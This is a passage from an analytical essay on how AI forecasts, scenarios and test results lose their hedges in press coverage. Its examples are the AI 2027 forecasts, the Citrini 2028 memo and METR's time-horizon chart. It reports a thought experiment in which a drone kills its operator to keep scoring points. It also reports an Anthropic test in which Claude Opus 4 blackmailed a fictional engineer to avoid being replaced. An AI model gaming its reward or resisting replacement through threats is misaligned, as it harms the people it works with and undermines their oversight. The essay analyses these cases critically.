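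Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI risk, and their median was also 5%. This makes it hard to argue that the result came from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers. Other biases are still possible. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

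Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior people with fewer emails to answer were more likely to respond to the survey. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have ranked the dangers differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says such surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

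The 2023 survey had three versions of the question, which AI Impacts assigned at random, and 95% of respondents answered one of them. Some critics noticed that only about a quarter had answered the version with the 100-year limit and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped the subject. Splitting respondents at random makes each group's answers less precise but doesn't bias them. Grace's reply is weaker for the 2022 survey, on which the popular version of the claim is based, because only 311 of its 738 respondents answered either of the two explicit questions.

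The wording of questions about timing greatly affected the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. It gave other respondents a set of years and asked for the probability by each, and their combined answers reached 50% at 34 years. Respondents also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not to be able to take over every occupation until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

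Answers about catastrophe were far more stable, with medians of 5% or 10% on all four questions, but each question asked for a percentage. In another study, researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". People then gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that the lower numbers might be no more reliable than the higher ones.

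She argues that the survey disproves the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, not that it gives a reliable forecast. The evidence supports that modest conclusion well, because it held under every change of wording AI Impacts tried. The evidence for any particular number is much weaker, so "5%" and "10%" are the parts of the result least worth repeating on their own.

Coverage of the critics also lost a hedge. *Scientific American* stated as fact in its headline that the survey exaggerates the risks, but wrote below the headline that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective".

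In a more recent survey, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted, but the difference could also come from the wording or from who responded.

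### Why the most likely year can come before the median

*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI companies automate programming and then the rest of AI research, producing AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. It has two endings, and AI wipes out humanity in only one of them. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and forecaster Eli Lifland.

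Much of the confusion over *AI 2027* concerns the difference between a forecast's modal year and its median. The modal year is the single year in which the forecaster thinks an event is most likely, and the median is the date by which she thinks it has a 50% chance of having happened. The two can differ widely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *AI 2027* authors define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. AGI can't arrive much sooner than the most likely date, because that date is already close, but it could arrive decades later. The table shows an invented forecast of this kind.

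| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 | 7% | 70% |
| 2032–2040 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | – |

The forecaster's modal year for AGI is 2027, meaning she thinks it is more likely to arrive then than in any other year. But she also sees a 70% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2027, and her cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until 2029. If she tells one newspaper "2027" and another "2029", readers who see both will think she has pushed her forecast back by two years, although it hasn't changed.

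The mode is also easier to shift than the median. If she moves three percentage points from 2027 to 2028, the modal year becomes 2028, but the median stays in 2029.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* started out as a median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in January 2024. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2027. When they published in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, Lifland's was 2031, and 2027 was only their modal year.

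### The retreat that newspapers reported

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and in January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its predictions. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists some of the stories. The *Guardian*'s headline kept a hedge, saying that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The headline in *Inc.*, a business magazine, began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The *Daily Mirror* promised readers "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

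The disputed dates were forecasts of when AI would reach certain levels of ability, such as AGI, not of when humanity would end. They lead to extinction only if the events of the scenario's worse ending also happen. The *Inc.* headline omits that condition and all the uncertainty about the date.

The AI Futures Project complained of three errors:

- Some stories implied that the authors had been confident that one of these levels would be reached in 2027. The authors had stressed their uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*.
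- Stories compared the old modal year with a new figure of a different kind. Most used the date that the new model gives when every uncertain input is set to its median value. This can differ considerably from the median of the model's results when the inputs vary. *The Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- Stories presented the date displayed on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's inputs. Lifland generally expects AGI later than Kokotajlo does.

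The authors had become less confident of an early date. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. If the earlier dates mean the middle of the year, as the authors assume in their graph, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Comparing the old mode of 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median makes his change look like three and a half years. The newspapers were right that his forecast had moved later, but they overstated how far it had moved and how sure he had been at first.

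The authors accept part of the blame. They call the comparison of mode and median wrong "but tricky", because they had not reported the old medians or the new mode very prominently. They also say that people other than the journalists had trouble working out how the authors' views had changed. They have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027* and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast.

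There is a good case that AI 2027's presentation invited the misreading. Its title names a year, and detailed forecasting models support its story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) says the scenario was filled with "concrete, falsifiable predictions" and goes on to score them. Lifland argued on AXRP that working through specific hypotheses in detail is valuable, even if a particular one is unlikely. That is a reasonable defence of writing such a scenario, but a reader who sees only the title cannot tell that its authors consider 2027 less likely than not.

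Some errors were also easier to avoid than others. A journalist who had read *AI 2027* should not have called it a confident forecast about 2027. Comparing the right medians was harder, because the journalist first had to find them.

Some later accounts still leave out the qualifiers in *AI 2027*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports the AI Impacts survey with its range of answers and the phrase "at least a 10% chance", but its table of experts' predictions for AGI lists *AI 2027* only as "2027". In July 2026, Axios' *First look* at a new proposal from the AI Futures Project described *AI 2027* as "a 2025 report predicting dire outcomes".

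### Back to 2027

The authors' forecasts soon moved in the other direction. They concern several levels of ability, which a news story could easily confuse.

| Date in 2026 | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January | AGI | Medians of December 2030 (Kokotajlo) and January 2035 (Lifland) |
| April | AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
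| September | Automation of the whole AI research process | About a 50% chance by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |
| November | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the September figure from Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), and the November forecasts from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The January and November AGI figures use essentially the same definition, so they can be compared directly. In ten months, the forecasters went from thinking AGI would probably take until the 2030s to giving it roughly even odds by the end of 2027.

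The main reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their own model with Kokotajlo's inputs had implied less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

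Their November forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. For a long time, they had left it unclear whether their forecasts assumed this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), they acknowledged that some of them had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns, although their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for them. They decided that all their forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Journalists who reported the forecasts before August could therefore hardly have included this condition.

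The second half of the November update's title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text includes "likely", the condition about a slowdown and a warning that the modelling may contain errors, but the title has only "Looks Like". The authors removed some of the qualifiers themselves, as Carlsmith did in his abstract. "After All" also suggests that they had once predicted 2027, stopped believing it and then returned to it, which is close to the story they had asked newspapers to correct in January.

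Newspaper readers who took "2027" as a firm prediction in 2025 misunderstood what the authors believed, but they may therefore turn out to have had a more accurate date than readers who learned the authors' median estimates.

### Were the cautious forecasts more accurate?

The recent record of AI forecasts gives little support to the assumption that the more cautious version of a claim is closer to the truth. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had made some of the forecasts himself, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic.

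| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
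| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The forecast about mathematics is the median from the latest AI Impacts survey, which more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024. It was wrong by almost 30 years about an event less than two years away. *AI 2027*, which many readers took for hype, was among the most accurate forecasts Todd considered. He writes that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate that comes from its authors' own grading. The scenario's revenue figure, however, was too low.

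A forecast can be cautious by expecting slow progress or by admitting it could be wrong. Todd mostly found fault with the first kind, so his results don't show that qualifiers are useless. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. A reader who saw that spread would have been less surprised by the result than one who saw a single median date. But stated uncertainty can also be too small. Todd gave ranges for his own formal forecasts, and three of the outcomes fell inside them, but the other two came much sooner than his ranges allowed.

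The misses are also not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often aimed halfway between the faster and slower trends. Many forecasters may have made the same reasonable guess, in which case dozens of forecasts were wrong for a single reason. Todd finds that cautious forecasts about the wider economy were right. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. His own forecast for AI companies' revenue may even prove too high.

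Todd scored forecasts of ability, revenue and economic effects, but no forecasts of catastrophe. The researchers who were so wrong about mathematics also put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 5%, and that estimate could still be right, or it could be far too high or too low. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but most of the AI Impacts questions about catastrophe had no deadline, so advanced AI arriving earlier than expected doesn't by itself make the answers wrong.

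His headline is limited to "Recent AI progress". The page's title for social media previews is "AI wasn't overhyped". Without the words "Recent" and "progress", it also seems to cover the warnings of catastrophe that he didn't score.

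## How do imagined scenarios and staged tests come to be reported as real events or predictions?

Readers who took *AI 2027* for a firm prediction had missed its status label, the wording that marks something as a scenario or a test. Losing that label changes what is being claimed, whereas losing a hedge only makes the claim stronger. A made-up story is reported as a real event, or a model's behaviour in a test is reported as something it did to real people. In the three AI cases below, the label was lost in the original speech, in headlines and rebuttals, and in headlines alone, respectively.

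### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on military aviation in London. Robinson and Bridgewater described his talk near the end of *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long report for the society. They wrote that "one simulated test saw" an AI-controlled drone hunt for anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator approving or forbidding each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because he kept it from earning points when he forbade a strike. When the trainers made it lose points for killing him, it destroyed the tower that carried his orders.

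The report quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". After the story spread, the Air Force denied ever running such a simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) adds that nobody has explained where outside the military it came from.

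Vice published one of the first news stories on 1 June, with a headline about a rogue drone that kills its operator in a "simulated test". According to its log of changes, Vice updated the story overnight as more facts came in.

| Time of update | What Vice changed |
|---|---|
| 1 June, 8:37 pm | Put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that nobody had died |
| 2 June, 12:55 am | Added the Air Force's denial |
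| 2 June, 7:30 am | Added that Hamilton "misspoke" and that the test was a thought experiment |

Insider and Fox News also had "simulation" in their headlines, according to a comparison by Channel 4. Both kept Hamilton's qualifier, but the qualifier itself was wrong. An Air Force spokeswoman said that his comments "were taken out of context", which blames the reporters. His quoted words don't support her claim, because he described training the system and what "we" did next.

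More checking might have raised doubts. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* describes several hours of calls to experts in defence and AI, who were all "very sceptical". One thought the story lacked "important context". But only the Air Force could say whether the test had happened, and Vice published before Hamilton's unit had replied to its questions.

Some people who passed the story on also dropped the word "simulation". Full Fact found a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that began "The Air Force trained an AI drone" and told the rest as fact, with the word "simulation" only in an attached screenshot. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) describes an Instagram video from 2 June, the day of the correction, in which the drone "had a mind of its own".

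The correction did not reach every version of the story. The Irish Times (2023) carried an early *Guardian* story that includes the Air Force's denial but not Hamilton's retraction, so its readers see a colonel and a spokeswoman contradicting each other. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* includes both statements at the end, but keeps the original headline and an opening that describes the attack as fact. Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* complained that the story "got a lot more play than the retraction". That is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

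Whether this was a simulation or a thought experiment changes what it shows. A simulation would have shown that a real training method produced a system that discovered this strategy, while the thought experiment shows only that the scoring rule would reward it. If a drone gains points for destroying missile sites and loses none for killing the person who forbids some of the strikes, killing that person raises its score. Whether a real system would discover this depends on how its designers build and train it, and they can also add safeguards. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that aircraft designers always include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can cut off the first.

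Hamilton said that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". He may be right, since AI researchers have long worried about systems that earn a high score in ways their designers never wanted. But this is an expert's opinion about what could happen, and his audience in London had heard it as the result of an experiment.

### A memo from the year 2028

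On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, posted an essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", on the newsletter site Substack. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, and Alap Shah wrote it. The opening, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, includes the sentence "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The essay is then written as a fictional memo dated June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse.

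In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers buy less, so sales fall and companies cut more jobs to protect profits. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack* quotes the memo's ending, which reminds readers that it is still February 2026.

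Five days later, on Bloomberg's podcast *Odd Lots*, van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of "maybe 10, 15 percent", according to the transcript in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). He said his own expectations were probably much closer to his critics' view, and he thought the disruption would take between 5 and 15 years.

Much of the coverage called the memo hypothetical but also used wording that presented it as a forecast. Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026) called the memo a "thought exercise" and its 2028 "fictional, hypothetical but scarily plausible". But it also said that Citrini "forecasts" the layoffs, and its headline has van Geelen warning of "the 2028 AI crisis nobody sees coming". Invezz's *Citrini research* goes further, with the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026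 highs by June 2028". The article calls this a scenario but never mentions that the memo wasn't a prediction.

The memo's past tense made it awkward to quote. One passage describes companies that had relied on customers being too busy to compare prices. Lichtenberg quoted it with the verbs changed to the present tense in square brackets: "Their moats [are] made of friction. And friction [is] going to zero." The brackets show the edit, but it turns a line of fiction into a claim about the present. Invezz mostly kept the memo's point of view. It wrote that estate agents' "commission structures have collapsed", and nothing in that sentence marks the collapse as imaginary.

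On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after the memo appeared, the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". CNBC reported that traders were citing the memo as one factor, according to Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*.

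Plenty of other factors were involved. The Associated Press report on the day's trading, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), doesn't mention the memo. It begins with President Trump's announcement that weekend of a 15% tariff on imports, up from the 10% he had announced on Friday. That report and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* also gave specific reasons for several of the large falls.

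| Company | Fall on 23 February | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (US-traded shares) | 16.4% | A disappointing drug trial |
| IBM | 13.1% | News that Anthropic's Claude can help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Doubts about the software companies it invests in |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Flights cancelled because of snow and wind |

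The memo may have contributed to KKR's fall, because it named the firm in its account of a crisis in private lending. But investors were already nervous about such firms after reports that Blue Owl, another of them, was restricting withdrawals. Nobody can say how much of the fall the memo caused, because there was so much other news that day.

The memo could have moved prices without investors mistaking it for a prediction. Suppose an investor had never considered such a crisis and now accepts van Geelen's probability of 10% to 15%. A 38% fall at those odds lowers the expected value of her shares by about 4% to 6%, if nothing else changes, so she has good reason to pay less for them even if she read every disclaimer. Oninvest reports that van Geelen told Bloomberg the memo had set off worries investors already had, and that he wouldn't have made it free if he had known shares would react.

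The next day, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), which mocked the idea that anyone could infer future job losses "with significant certainty from a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack". It kept the memo's label but accused the memo of a certainty that its authors had disclaimed. *Fortune*'s report on the rebuttal, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, likewise describes the memo as "financial fiction" but then says that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". IBTimes UK's headline, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*, drops the label and calls the memo a prediction.

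Flight's economic arguments don't depend on that misreading. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. He also argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would need far more computing power, and that companies would keep people for any tasks where this made computing cost more than human labour. He added that higher productivity normally lowers prices and raises real incomes, and that the owners of AI would spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. The economist Paul Krugman made a related objection in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepted that technology can quickly destroy an industry, as streaming destroyed video rental shops, but could think of no case in which this had caused a general economic crisis. He thought it could cause one only if the losers were deep in debt, and saw no evidence that they were.

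Van Geelen replied on the podcast that the job advertisements included jobs for AI engineers, so a rising total could hide a change in who was being hired. He also argued that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because companies can add it to software people already use, as they once added spellcheck.

These are fair arguments to have about a scenario. The memo claims that each step could lead to the next, and a critic can dispute that without believing that the whole sequence was predicted. Calling the memo "not a prediction" doesn't excuse any bad economics in it, but does rule out the common reply that it will be refuted if unemployment is 5% in June 2028.

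### The model that blackmailed an engineer

The third case involves an experiment that a company really ran, whereas the drone test never took place and the memo was fiction. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, a report on how a new model behaved in tests. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted its account of one test. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

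The model would then "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied the replacement had different values. The scenario left it few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. When the testers gave it more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers.

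Many headlines left out the test. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reads like news of a workplace scandal, though the summary directly below the headline says that this happened "in a fictional test". Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), at least describes an ability rather than an incident, and the article mentions the fictional emails. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* also explains the set-up in its text, but its headline replaces the victim, an invented engineer at an invented company, with the people who made Claude.

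PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and wrote in the article that the figure "requires context". The figure is Claude's blackmail rate in one version of one test, but without that context it sounds like the rate at which Claude blackmails people. Notebookcheck mentioned the test in its opening sentence, which says that the model often resorts to blackmail "when a test scenario corners" it. A short version of the finding can therefore include the test and still be easy to read.

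On one reading, such coverage misled people by hiding how artificial the setting was. The testers supplied the threat, the secret and the instruction to think about long-term goals, and they removed most of the alternatives. An email about an affair that arrives just when it would give the model leverage is also a familiar plot device. The model may have identified the scenario as that kind of story and continued it, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

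The other reading is that a contrived test is still informative. Car makers crash cars into walls to find out how they fail, even though few drivers will ever hit a wall that way. Similarly, a company that gives a model access to its email needs to know, before a real case occurs, whether any combination of instructions and information could lead to blackmail. Even if the model was only continuing a story, a threat sent from a real account would reach a real person. Willison reports that in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic later tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own. The result is therefore unlikely to have come from a quirk of Claude Opus 4, though a flaw in the test design could have affected all 16.

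The test shows that the model was capable of blackmail and would sometimes choose it, but the 84% rate is almost no evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. It is harder to tell how closely a real situation would have to resemble the test for blackmail to occur. Access to company email and an instruction to pursue a goal are fairly ordinary, but it is much rarer for a model to also have a compromising secret about the right person and hardly any other way to act. The model preferred to plead when it had more options, which suggests that blackmail would become less common as the setting became more realistic, though it is unclear by how much. A reader who first believes that Claude threatened a real engineer may wrongly dismiss the result after learning that it was "only a test".

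Coverage like this may also discourage openness. The public learned about the blackmail because Anthropic tested for such behaviour and published the result. A company that hadn't run the test, or hadn't published it, would have avoided the headlines even if its model behaved just as badly. If publishing a bad result mainly leads to stories about a model that blackmails its makers, other developers have a reason to test less or to report their tests more vaguely. Anthropic still published its larger study after the headlines, but it presents itself as a company focused on safety, so its example is weak evidence of what a competitor with less to gain from candour would do.

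### "Business as usual" in climate science

Climate researchers had a similar problem with RCP8.5, one of several scenarios for future greenhouse gas concentrations developed for the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It leads to about 5°C of warming. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), its developers meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual".

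"Business as usual" can mean a world with little or no climate policy, or the future we should expect if nothing unusual happens. A writer can intend the first meaning and a reader can understand the second, even if the wording never changes. In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome. Scientific American reported at the time that some experts feared unreasonable scenarios could make international climate targets look less achievable than they are, so the mistake doesn't simply make people more willing to act.

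Other climate scientists disagreed about how much the correction mattered. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, likened the comment to an earlier article in which Hausfather expected about 3°C of warming, rather than the 3–5°C typically cited from IPCC projections. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual", as the IPCC's last report had already suggested, but found the change "just not very substantive" and thought there were bigger questions.

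News coverage of the correction introduced a new error. The Inside Climate News headline *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* suggests that the worst case had become milder, but Hausfather and Peters had argued about how likely it was, not how bad it would be. The article also said RCP8.5 was meant to show a "business as usual" world, the description that their comment had asked people to abandon.

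### What the cases have in common

These cases suggest why some labels are easy to lose. They can't show how often a scenario keeps its label, because people remember them only because the labels were lost or wrong.

The memo printed its label separately from the claims it applied to. Van Geelen said that the essay had tried three times to remind readers that it was still 2026, and that people will ignore a warning even in bold capitals. But someone who sees a chart, a quotation or a headline may never reach the page with the warning. Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which imitated news reports of a Martian invasion and told listeners only occasionally that it was a play, so anyone who tuned in between announcements heard only the news reports.

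The past tense made this worse. Hamilton said that the drone "killed the operator", and the memo described markets that had already collapsed. If he had said that such a drone would kill its operator, each sentence would have shown, even when quoted alone, that the event was hypothetical. The blackmail case is different. The model did write the threats, so the past tense was correct, but reports left out that everyone else in the story was invented.

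All three AI stories also have a simple plot in which something acts for a reason anyone can understand. Someone shortening such a story will naturally keep the plot and cut the set-up. *Fortune*'s headline about Claude mentions the affair, which was only a prop in the test, but not the test itself. A scenario can lose its label even without characters or a plot, though. RCP8.5 lost its label because a familiar phrase replaced its technical name.

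Writers add exact figures and dates to make a scenario easier to imagine, but each added detail makes events less likely to match it. Van Geelen's 10% to 15% only makes sense as the chance of a range of crises roughly like the one described, rather than of a fall of exactly 38% by June 2028. The Invezz headline presented one of the least likely parts of the memo as its forecast.

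## What happens to the limits on measurements of AI capability?

A test score describes an actual result, so it has no "scenario" label to lose, but it does have technical limits, such as which tasks the testers chose, what they counted as success and how precise the result is. A journalist has to explain these limits or cut them. The best-known case is the time-horizon chart by METR, the organisation whose estimate of Anthropic's progress shifted the *AI 2027* authors' forecasts. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) argued that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme, and quoted a METR researcher who thinks people read too much into the graph.

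### How METR makes the number

An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI agents attempt the same ones. A task's difficulty is the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it, or an estimate if METR has no reliable time.

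METR then fits a curve for each model, which gives its chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the model's time horizon and β shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

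The chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They wrote that "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks", AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The paper's original title was *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR later added "Software", so the title now includes the limit on scope.

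### What people took it to mean

In January 2026 METR published a note in which one of the paper's main authors listed what the measure doesn't show. He thought many people overstated the measure's precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. The table combines his list with the FAQ from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for the chart.

| Misreading of a four-hour horizon | What it means |
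|---|---|
| The model can work alone for four hours | It has an even chance at a task that takes a skilled person four hours, and usually finishes much faster when it succeeds |
| It can do any four-hour task | The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| People can safely hand it any shorter task | It still fails at some shorter tasks, and some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |
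| It can replace an experienced employee for half a day | The tasks need little background knowledge, so the fair comparison is a new hire or a freelancer |
| A model with an eight-hour horizon automates twice as much work | Its remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix |

The limit to software matters because horizons differ widely between fields. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it got similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. One estimate puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

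The limit to software tasks disappeared early. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, noted that METR's paper didn't claim to cover tasks in general, but that social media posts treated it as if it did. A year later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) mentioned that METR assesses software development, but then said that AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, when what doubled was the length of the software tasks AI could complete.

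The 50% success rate also tends to be left out. A New York Times article, which The Star republished as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, questions what the chart measures and explains that it covers only programming and AI research. But it also describes the tasks as ones an agent could complete "reliably", a word few people would use for an agent that fails half the time. It introduces the exercise as a way to find out how long agents can work before getting stuck, which is the first misreading on the author's list.

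On the curve above, with β at 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would reach 98% success only on tasks of about five minutes. That figure is an illustration, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. One argument in the discussion on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that the same 50% success rate can be transformative or disastrous. A programmer who checks every result can keep the successes and discard the failures, but a company that sends the output straight to customers can't.

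Even "half the time" can mean two things. A model could always succeed at half of all four-hour tasks and always fail at the rest, or it could succeed at each one on half of its attempts. METR's example, GPT-5, falls in between, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kinds of task fall in which third can therefore get much better results than the average suggests.

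The error margin may be the most widely dropped limit. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about eleven times the lower. The list's author wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

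The error margins then grew. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she didn't take the number literally. The interval was wide because METR had too few hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, so the best models failed few of them. In May, METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

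### What the critics dispute

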